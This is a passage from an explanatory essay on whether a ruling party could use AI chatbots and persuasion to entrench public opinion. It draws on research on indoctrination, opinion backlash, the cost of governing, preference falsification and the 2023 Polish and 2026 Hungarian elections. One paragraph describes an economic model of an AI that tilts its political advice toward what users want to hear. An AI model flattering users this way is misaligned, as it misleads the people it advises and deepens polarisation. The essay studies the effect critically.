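The model concerns facts. Support for a toll is partly a matter of taste, but it also depends on factual beliefs, such as whether the toll reduces traffic. The loop amplifies whatever errors happen to come early, much as early draws shape the mix in a Pólya urn, so it would not favour Party A in particular. Party A would benefit only if it could influence what people believed before the loop took hold.

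Qiu and colleagues next used a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, to simulate 100 people and an "authority" they consulted. The authority's information came entirely from the simulated people. On all four topics, including whether population decline would benefit the young, the group started with varied opinions and ended near one extreme. This is weak evidence about real people because one model played every part, the researchers told the simulated people how much to trust the authority, and no new evidence arrived from outside.

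The researchers also analysed 837,989 real conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models through another website over about a year. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages. After each of three model updates, the trend in variety turned downwards. But over the whole period, variety fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5. Among the most active users, tracked individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two did so clearly.

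Even a clear fall in variety would not mean that people agreed more, because two users who both ask about abortion share a concept but may hold opposite views on it. Qiu and colleagues say they don't know why the drops occurred and call for randomised experiments.

It is also unclear how many people let AI form their opinions. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, distinguish asking a chatbot for information from acting on its answer with little checking or thought. Most studies cover asking for information, or ask people what they would be willing to do. If people do rely on AI heavily, developers can't break the loop just by removing AI-written text from their training data, because the human writers' views would already reflect earlier models. But Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno don't think uniform opinion is inevitable, since people may distrust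 AI, ask it different questions or use models that give different answers.

Personalised models could push people's views further apart. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) models an AI whose objective includes both accuracy and making its user feel good, so it tilts its advice towards what the user would like to believe. Users who underestimate this tilt mistake flattery for information, which leads to polarisation and more radical views. Such an AI might protect Party A's supporters from doubt, but it would do the same for Party B's. Party A would then find it easier to keep its majority but harder to enlarge it.

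### Attitudes that outlived the regimes that taught them

Governments have sometimes shaped opinions that lasted for decades. The best-known evidence comes from Nazi Germany, where the regime taught racial hatred throughout the school curriculum and made children join the Hitler Youth. Racial ideology filled 45 of the 105 pages in the movement's training handbook.

In *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, Voigtländer and Voth (2015) used surveys from 1996 and 2006, more than fifty years after the Nazi regime fell. The surveys covered about 5,300 people with German parents and grandparents in 264 towns and cities. The researchers counted people as committed anti-Semites if they gave extreme answers to three questions, such as whether Jews have too much influence in the world. Among people born outside the 1930s, 3.6 percent met this definition. After accounting for education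 and other differences, the researchers found that the share was 5.8 percentage points higher among people born in the 1930s, who were between 6 and 15 when the war ended.

People born in the 1930s also lived through war, defeat and hunger as children, so their schooling may not explain the whole difference. But the effect was strongest in places that had voted for anti-Semitic parties between 1890 and 1912, which suggests that indoctrination worked by building on older prejudice. The effect was no larger in areas with more radios, cinema seats or Nazi party members. Voigtländer and Voth conclude that schools and youth organisations mattered most. They infer this partly by elimination, because nearly every child attended the same kind of school, leaving no unexposed group for comparison.

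Families probably helped these attitudes persist. In an earlier paper, *(Re-) Shaping Hatred* (2012), Voigtländer and Voth found evidence that parents passed them on to their children. The 2015 study also found that towns where indoctrination had worked best still had more anti-Semitism among people born after 1945, and even among those born after 1975.

A belief can persist for a lifetime in part of the population without coming close to deciding policy. The Allies abolished the Nazi race laws in 1945, when the attitudes behind them were presumably far more common than in 1996. By the time of the surveys, people born in the 1930s made up about 17 percent of respondents, so a 5.8-point difference among them added only about 1 percentage point to the national share of committed anti-Semites.

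East Germany is a case closer to ordinary politics. *Good-bye Lenin (or Not?)* (2007), by Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln, compared East and West Germans after reunification. East Germans were more likely to want the state to provide for people, even after accounting for the fact that many would gain from it financially. The difference was greatest among older people, who had lived under Communism the longest. It was shrinking, and the paper estimated that it would take 20 to 40 years to disappear.

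If the difference shrank by equal amounts each year, it would lose 10 to 20 percent of its original size in each four-year term, so 80 to 90 percent would remain after one term. In the longest chatbot follow-up, only 14 percent of the effect remained after ten months. With the usual numbers (*H* = 1, *k* = 10, β = 0.9 and π = 0.5), a party whose persuasion lasted as well as the German difference could build a lock if it inherited 63 to 65 percent support, slightly more than the 60 percent it would need if nothing faded. But the East German state had four decades to produce these attitudes, and people acquired them by living under its institutions as well as by hearing its propaganda.

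Lessons can change attitudes faster than that. Between 2004 and 2010, Chinese provinces introduced new politics textbooks at different times, so students in neighbouring school years learned from different books. Davide Cantoni and colleagues surveyed students at Peking University for *Curriculum and Ideology*. Those who had used the new textbooks viewed China's system of government more favourably and were more sceptical of free markets, as the government had intended. The evidence on whether they also behaved differently was mixed. The study covered only one elite university, and its students had left school fairly recently, so it can't show whether the effect lasts for decades.

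Italian commercial television had a lasting political effect, even though its early programmes were mostly entertainment. In the early 1980s, Silvio Berlusconi's channels reached some towns years before others. In *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV*, Ruben Durante, Paolo Pinotti and Andrea Tesei found that people with early access were more likely to vote for Berlusconi's party in 1994, when he first ran for office, and that the difference persisted for five elections. People who had watched as children grew up less interested in civic life and did worse on tests of basic skills. The channels seem to have made viewers more receptive to a later campaign. An experiment that measures opinions immediately after a political conversation would miss this kind of effect.

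### What a party could copy in one term

A single chatbot conversation lasts about ten minutes and reaches an adult who can hear many other views. The German and Chinese governments taught young people for years and kept rival views out of the classroom. Many of Berlusconi's viewers watched his channels for hours a day from early childhood, although Italy also had public television. So a monopoly may not be necessary for lasting influence if exposure is long enough and people seek it out for reasons other than politics.

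AI could provide that kind of exposure if children used the same tutor or companion throughout their school years. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno write that young people already seem more willing than older people to treat AI assistants as a source of guidance. Nobody has followed children through years of such use, so the chatbot experiments on adults may understate its potential effect.

The German results also suggest that persuasion lasts best where family and neighbours already agree with it. This fits the two-term model, in which enlarging a majority is easier than creating one. Party A's lessons would therefore probably work worst in the towns that vote for Party B, where Party A most needs new supporters.

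A long programme of teaching is difficult when parties alternate in power. School lasts twelve years, or three Lorvian terms, and Party B governs for at least one of them. It can then rewrite the textbooks and change the tutor's instructions before most children have finished school.

Even a very effective curriculum would change the support share slowly. In one four-year term, Party A would teach everyone aged 6 to 17, and these twelve age groups would eventually make up about a fifth of an electorate whose ages span sixty years. If the lessons raised their support for the toll by 20 points for life, national support would rise by about 4 points. The youngest would not vote until two terms after Party A had left office. A company that supplied the tutor under both governments could teach them for all twelve years before they could vote.

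## What pushes opinion and power back?

Party A has to govern while it persuades Lorvians to support the toll, and governing usually loses a party votes. That doesn't happen in Kunievsky's model, where the public never reacts against a policy, the rival never changes its programme, and everyone who claims to support the toll means it. Real publics and parties differ on all three points, mostly in ways that make power and opinion harder to hold, although a rival that changes its programme can make the toll more likely to survive.

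### The public as thermostat

When pollsters ask about government spending, they usually ask whether it is too high, too low or about right. In *The Public as Thermostat* (1995), the political scientist Christopher Wlezien points out that the answers measure a difference:

*R* = *W* − *P*,

where *W* is how much of a policy the public wants, *P* is how much it gets, and *R* is how much more it would like. If the government does more and people's wishes stay the same, *R* falls. Wlezien checked whether Americans' demand for more spending fell when the government spent more. It did, both for defence and for a group of social programmes taken together.

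Reagan's military build-up is the best-known case. In the General Social Survey, a long-running American poll, over half of respondents in 1980 thought the country spent too little on defence. Defence spending then rose by about a third after inflation, and by 1985 only about one in seven thought so. Some of this change would probably have happened anyway, because 1980 was an unusually anxious year, with Iran holding American diplomats hostage and Soviet troops newly in Afghanistan. Opinion on immigration turned faster. Gallup found that 55 percent of Americans wanted less immigration in 2024, but only 30 percent did in mid-2025, a few months after Donald Trump returned to office and began restricting it.

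A party can undo its own successful persuasion campaign by taking policy further than the public wants. Suppose Lorvians want a toll of 3 crowns on average and the toll is 2. Party A persuades them to want 4, then raises the toll to 6. Lorvians now want it cut by 2 crowns.

If the toll is either on or off, people can't ask for a bit less of it, but support may still fall while the toll is in force. If support fell by 5 points before Party B could act, Party A would have to leave office with 87 percent support instead of 82. Party A would then build a semi-lock only if it inherited 65 percent support instead of 60.

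Opinion doesn't swing back on every issue. *The Dynamics of Public Opinion* (2021), by Mary Layton Atkinson and colleagues, finds thermostatic movement mainly on issues that divide the two American parties. On a smaller group of cultural issues, opinion has moved in one direction for decades, whoever was in power. Support for same-sex marriage rose from 27 percent in 1996 to about 70 percent in the early 2020s. No government has to maintain a majority like that, but no government campaign created it either. Party A would most want to lock in opinion on the issues that divide the parties, and those are the issues where opinion is most likely to swing back.

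The swing doesn't favour either party in the long run. Once Party B abolished the toll, some Lorvians would start to miss it, much as the Affordable Care Act gained supporters when Republicans were about to repeal it.

### The cost of governing

Governments also lose votes for reasons that have little to do with any one policy. Peter Nannestad and Martin Paldam (2002), in *The Cost of Ruling*, found that the average government in an established democracy loses a little over 2 percentage points of the vote by serving a normal term. The loss was similar across quite different countries and party systems, though it can be much larger in a bad year. John Burn-Murdoch of the Financial Times reported that in 2024 every governing party facing a national election in a developed country lost vote share, for the first time in almost 120 years of records.

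Losing two points is enough to unseat a party that won narrowly, but not a dominant one. If a Lorvian party first wins with 55 percent and loses 2.25 points each term, it wins the next two elections with 52.75 and 50.5 percent, and loses the one after with 48.25. By then it has governed for three full terms, or twelve years, which is plenty of time to rewrite a curriculum or fill a court.

American presidential elections roughly follow this pattern. From 1952 to 2024, a party that had held the White House for one term kept it in seven of ten elections, while a party that had held it for longer kept it in one of nine. Part of the difference is that a party defending a single term can usually run a sitting president.

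It isn't clear why governing parties tend to lose votes. Voters may blame governments for bad news more than they credit them for good news, or promises may lose their appeal over time. Wlezien (2017) suggests that policy is part of the explanation, because a party that stays in office tends to move policy further from what the public wants. If so, a party that persuaded the public to want its policies might lose fewer votes. But this is hard to reconcile with *Is opinion-policy congruence rewarded at the ballot box?*, which found that governments with more popular policies did no better at the next election.

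The support that parties lose by governing therefore helps keep rival parties taking turns in power. It does nothing to restore the old policy, since the new government may keep the one it inherits.

### A rival that gives in and wins

Britain's Labour Party lost four general elections in a row between 1979 and 1992, the first three to Margaret Thatcher. Her governments sold state-owned industries, let tenants buy their council houses, restricted strikes and cut the top rate of income tax from 83 to 40 percent. Labour opposed nearly all of this at the time.

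Under Tony Blair, Labour dropped its constitutional commitment to public ownership in 1995. Its 1997 manifesto promised to leave income tax rates alone and to keep the main parts of Thatcher's trade union laws, and the party also accepted the Conservatives' spending limits for two years. It won 418 of 659 seats and governed for thirteen years. Thatcher reportedly named Blair and New Labour as her greatest achievement. That overstated her influence, because Labour also introduced a minimum wage, taxed the windfall profits of the privatised utilities and created parliaments in Scotland and Wales, though it did not reverse the main privatisations.

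The same choice would be easy for Party B. With support for the toll at 82 percent, the party would keep it anyway, because abolishing it would cost too much. Promising to keep the toll therefore gives up nothing and removes a reason for most Lorvians to vote against the party. The toll is then safer than before, and the election is competitive again. Kunievsky's model can't show this, because its two elites want opposite things in every term and win office whatever they promise.

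The toll may become more popular. In *Follow the Leader?* (2012), Gabriel Lenz found that American voters often adopt the positions of politicians they already support, and less often choose politicians by their positions. If Party B's leaders stop attacking the toll, many of their voters will probably stop minding it, even if Party A doesn't campaign for it.

But New Labour is weak evidence that Thatcher changed people's minds. The political scientist Ivor Crewe pointed out in the 1980s that voters were moving away from her on taxes and spending. In 1979, about as many people wanted tax cuts as wanted better public services. By 1987, far more wanted better services, as Wlezien's thermostat model would predict. Labour adapted because it kept losing, and because some of the changes had created groups of beneficiaries that were hard to take on, including more than a million households that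 had bought their council homes. So a party may accept a rival's policy even if most of the public never came to like it.

Parties also take time to adapt. Labour took eighteen years and four election defeats, and a party with powerful activists or open primaries may be unable to adapt. People who still hate the toll may leave for a smaller party, although a voting system like Britain's limits the damage they can do.

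### The advantage of speaking last

Most persuasion experiments expose people to one side. Dennis Chong and James Druckman (2010), in *Dynamic Public Opinion*, tested the effect of both sides' arguments about the Patriot Act (an American anti-terrorism law) and a plan to limit urban growth. When people read opposing arguments together, the two largely cancelled out. When they read them at different times, most people gave more weight to the later one, because the effect of the earlier one had faded. The main exception was people who had formed a firm judgement when they read the first argument, who tended to stick to it.

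When rival parties alternate in power, their campaigns reach the public one after the other. Suppose Party A raises support for the toll by 10 points, and 40 percent of that gain remains a month later, when Party B runs an equally effective campaign against the toll. Support ends up 6 points lower than it started. Party A would do better to get Lorvians to think hard enough to reach a firm view, but in the one experiment that tested whether GPT-4 could strengthen existing political attitudes, it did not.

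Chong and Druckman gave people similar amounts of each argument. But a government can repeat its message every day and keep the opposition off the air, so the opposition may never get to speak last.

### Warnings, and dislike of being persuaded by a machine

People resist persuasion when they suspect the persuader. DiGiuseppe and Robison had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Among those who got no warning, 34.4 percent completely reversed their view. Another group first read that ChatGPT was biased against their party and saw a picture of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from the other side. In that group, 22.1 percent did so, and the average change was 28 percent smaller. The warned group also wrote more and argued back more.

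A warning can work without mentioning parties. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told people that chatbots "can be 'prompted' to persuade or manipulate" and may present only one side. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, this cut the change in people's views by 48 percent. Telling them which way the chatbot would argue made no clear difference. The warning did not significantly lower their general trust in AI. The true reduction may be larger, because some people who gave an extreme answer the first time would have given a milder one the second time anyway. Since the chatbot usually argued against people's starting position, these shifts looked like persuasion, but the warning couldn't have prevented them.

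As with fading, halving a campaign's effect makes the same result four times as expensive. In Kunievsky's model, whether this prevents locks depends on whose campaigns the warning weakens. The table uses the usual values (*H* = 1, *k* = 10, β = 0.9 and π = 0.5).

| Whose persuasion the warning halves | Support needed for a lock | Support Party A must inherit |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 82% | 60% |
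| Both parties' | 66% | 55% |
| Only Party A's | 82% | 71% |
| Only Party B's | 66% | 45% |

Teaching everyone to distrust political chatbots makes it easier to lock in public opinion, because it also protects Party A's existing majority. If Party A can convince the public that only its rival's chatbots are biased, it can lock in opinion even if it starts with minority support. But neither experiment shows that a warning's effect lasts for years, since people read the warning minutes before the conversation.

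General knowledge of AI is probably not enough to protect people from AI persuasion. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), 407 people decided whether to approve a budget that experts had recommended, and then heard an AI assistant argue against it. Those who rated their own AI literacy higher relied on the assistant more, though they trusted it no more than others did.

Voters may also punish a party for using chatbots. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to imagine being contacted by a campaign that disagreed with them on an issue they cared about. When the contact came from an AI chatbot instead of a person, people rated it less acceptable, by a little over half a point on a seven-point scale. They also found it more threatening to their freedom and thought worse of the organisation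 behind it, but they were just as willing to take part. Party A might therefore lose goodwill, and perhaps votes, even if its chatbots could still reach as many people. People might react differently to a real conversation than to a description of one.

### Agreement that people only pretend to

In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran describes how people hide unpopular opinions to avoid trouble, which he calls preference falsification. Each person's silence makes the opinion look rarer than it is, and this gives others a reason to stay silent too.

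Suppose eight out of ten Lorvians secretly dislike the toll. Each will admit it only once enough others have, and the numbers they need are 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. The first person speaks out, but everyone else needs at least two critics, so the toll seems to have 90 percent support. Then one of the two people who needed two critics becomes slightly braver and needs only one. That person speaks out, which makes two critics and brings in a third, and so on until all eight have spoken. Apparent support falls from 90 to 20 percent, although nobody has changed their mind about the toll.

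Kuran used this kind of reasoning to explain why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone. In a survey a few months after the Berlin Wall fell, 76 percent of East Germans said the revolution had taken them completely by surprise, and many of them had presumably taken part in it.

Public opinion may therefore be easier to reverse than it looks to Party B. At 90 percent apparent support, Kunievsky's formula puts the cost of getting back to an even split at 1.6, so Party B would not try, even though it would only need to make one person a little braver. But pretended support protects the toll as well as real support would, for as long as Party B trusts the polls.

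Apparent unity can also be real. In *Is Putin's Popularity Real?* (2017), Timothy Frye and colleagues asked Russians about Vladimir Putin in a way that hid each person's answer from the interviewer. Estimated approval in early 2015 was still about 80 percent, within ten points of what people said openly. In a democracy, a secret ballot lets people express a hidden opinion without waiting for others to speak up first.

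A small group can also change what the majority does by refusing to go along with it. In *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention*, Damon Centola and colleagues (2018) paid people in ten online groups to agree on a name for a face in a picture. Once each group had settled on a name, the researchers added participants who persistently used a different one. The new name took over when these participants made up about a quarter of the group, but not when there were fewer.

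On these numbers, the 18 percent who oppose an 82 percent majority would be too few to overturn it. But the participants had no reason to prefer one name to another, and they earned money when their choices matched. Few people would change their view of a toll just to match their neighbours. The experiment is a better guide to what people are willing to say in public, which is where pretended agreement starts to break down.

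### Poland and Hungary

Elections in Poland in 2023 and Hungary in 2026 were hard tests of these forces. The ruling parties lost both, even though they had spent years bending the media and the state to their advantage.

| | Poland, October 2023 | Hungary, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling party | Law and Justice | Fidesz, with a small ally |
| Consecutive years in power | 8 | 16 |
| Its vote | 35%, down from 44% in 2019 | 39%, down from 54% in 2022 |
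| Turnout | 74% | 80% |
| Seats won by the next government | 248 of 460 | 141 of 199 |
| Could it change the constitution alone? | No | Yes |

The vote losses were 8 and 15 points, several times the average loss for a governing party. In Poland, Law and Justice still won the most votes and seats. It lost power because three opposition groups together had a majority and agreed to govern under Donald Tusk. In Marx and colleagues' terms, this was an executive turnover without an electoral one.

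Hungary's ruling party, Fidesz, lost the 2026 election even though, according to Political Capital's *Hungarian Citizen Election Report* (2026), pro-government outlets made up over 80 percent of the country's traditional media. The Tisza party of Péter Magyar, a former Fidesz insider, won 53.2 percent of the list vote to Fidesz's 38.6, according to Daily News Hungary's *Hungary election 2026* (2026). *Observation of the parliamentary elections in Hungary* (2026), a report for the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly (PACE), found that the government got about 43 percent of news airtime on the state channel M1 and Fidesz another 22, mostly neutral or positive, while Tisza got about 29 percent, mostly negative.

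PACE attributes Fidesz's decline to high inflation, a stagnant economy, worsening public services and a scandal over a presidential pardon. Broadcasters can blame Ukraine or Brussels for high prices, but viewers still have to pay those prices. Magyar also adopted some Fidesz positions. For example, he promised to keep the border fence that Viktor Orbán, the Fidesz prime minister, had built against migrants, so voters who liked the fence could change the government without losing it.

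Fidesz used AI openly. Its official Facebook account posted an AI-generated video in which a young girl asks after her father, who is then executed, apparently in Ukraine. Orbán's account posted an AI-generated video of Magyar taking a late-night call from Ursula von der Leyen, the head of the European Commission. Both posts carried AI labels, according to the *Statement of Preliminary Findings and Conclusions* (2026) from ODIHR and the other main international election observers. Other AI videos warned that Tisza would raise taxes or bring back conscription. PACE also mentions anonymous TikTok accounts that spread fabricated news reports.

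As with the AI ads in the American midterms, we can't tell from the result whether these videos lost votes or saved some. But the campaign does show that posting more doesn't guarantee a larger audience. Google and Meta had stopped selling political ads in the European Union, so parties depended on posts that people chose to watch and share. Political Capital found that Fidesz politicians posted twice as much as Tisza's candidates, but Tisza's candidates reached two to three times as many people. The number of posts would therefore have been a misleading measure of opinion, because it put Fidesz ahead.

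Neither election shows that a captured media system is harmless. Fidesz had won the three previous elections with much the same advantages, and Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, with a press that largely supported him, kept the Turkish presidency in 2023 despite very high inflation.

Undoing the previous government's changes was harder in Poland. Tusk's coalition lacked the three-fifths majority needed to override a presidential veto. President Andrzej Duda, an ally of the former ruling party, Law and Justice, blocked many of the coalition's reforms or sent them to a constitutional court full of the old majority's appointees. Thousands of judges with disputed appointments stayed in their posts. In the 2025 election to replace Duda, the coalition's candidate lost by less than two percentage points to Karol Nawrocki, whom Law and Justice supported.

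In Hungary, Fidesz had put many of its rules into laws that only a two-thirds majority could change, and had given its appointees long terms. The seven elected members of the national election commission, for instance, have terms until September 2031. But Fidesz had also designed an electoral system that gives the largest party extra seats. Sadurski (2026), in *Magyar's Constitutional Moment*, points out that the 2026 result almost exactly mirrors the one in 2022, when Fidesz turned 54 percent of the vote into 68 percent of the seats. This time the extra seats went to Tisza, which finished eight seats above the two-thirds line. If it had fallen just short, Magyar would have been in much the same position as Tusk.

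Magyar's government moved fast, amending the constitution in July 2026 to end the terms of the president, Tamás Sulyok, and the head of the Constitutional Court, Péter Polt, according to Global Rift's *Can Hungary Undo Orbánism Without Copying It?* (2026). Jaraczewski (2026), in *Magyar's Rule of Law Chainsaw Risks Cutting Down the Roots*, considers their removal dangerous but necessary. The Constitutional Court can still constrain the government. In December, at the request of the new president, András Baka, it blocked a law on state assets, and the bill went back to parliament, as Pester Lloyd's *Lex MBH-4iG gescheitert* (2026) reports.

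Fidesz's private media and local networks are harder for a new government to remove, because it can't simply repeal them by constitutional amendment. But they may still shrink, because part of their strength came from Fidesz holding office. PACE notes that the state was the country's largest advertiser and gave most of its business to friendly outlets.

The new majority is now making rules that its successors will inherit. *Így készül az új alkotmány* (Gábor, 2026) reports that it plans a new constitution, with advice from a 40-member body that will include the opposition but have no power to decide. New term limits also restrict who can compete. Global Rift reports that prime ministers are limited to eight years in office, counting terms since 1990, which bars Orbán from returning. Members of parliament may now serve no more than 12 years, including past terms. This forces out many experienced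 Fidesz politicians but hardly affects Tisza, which had no seats before 2026.
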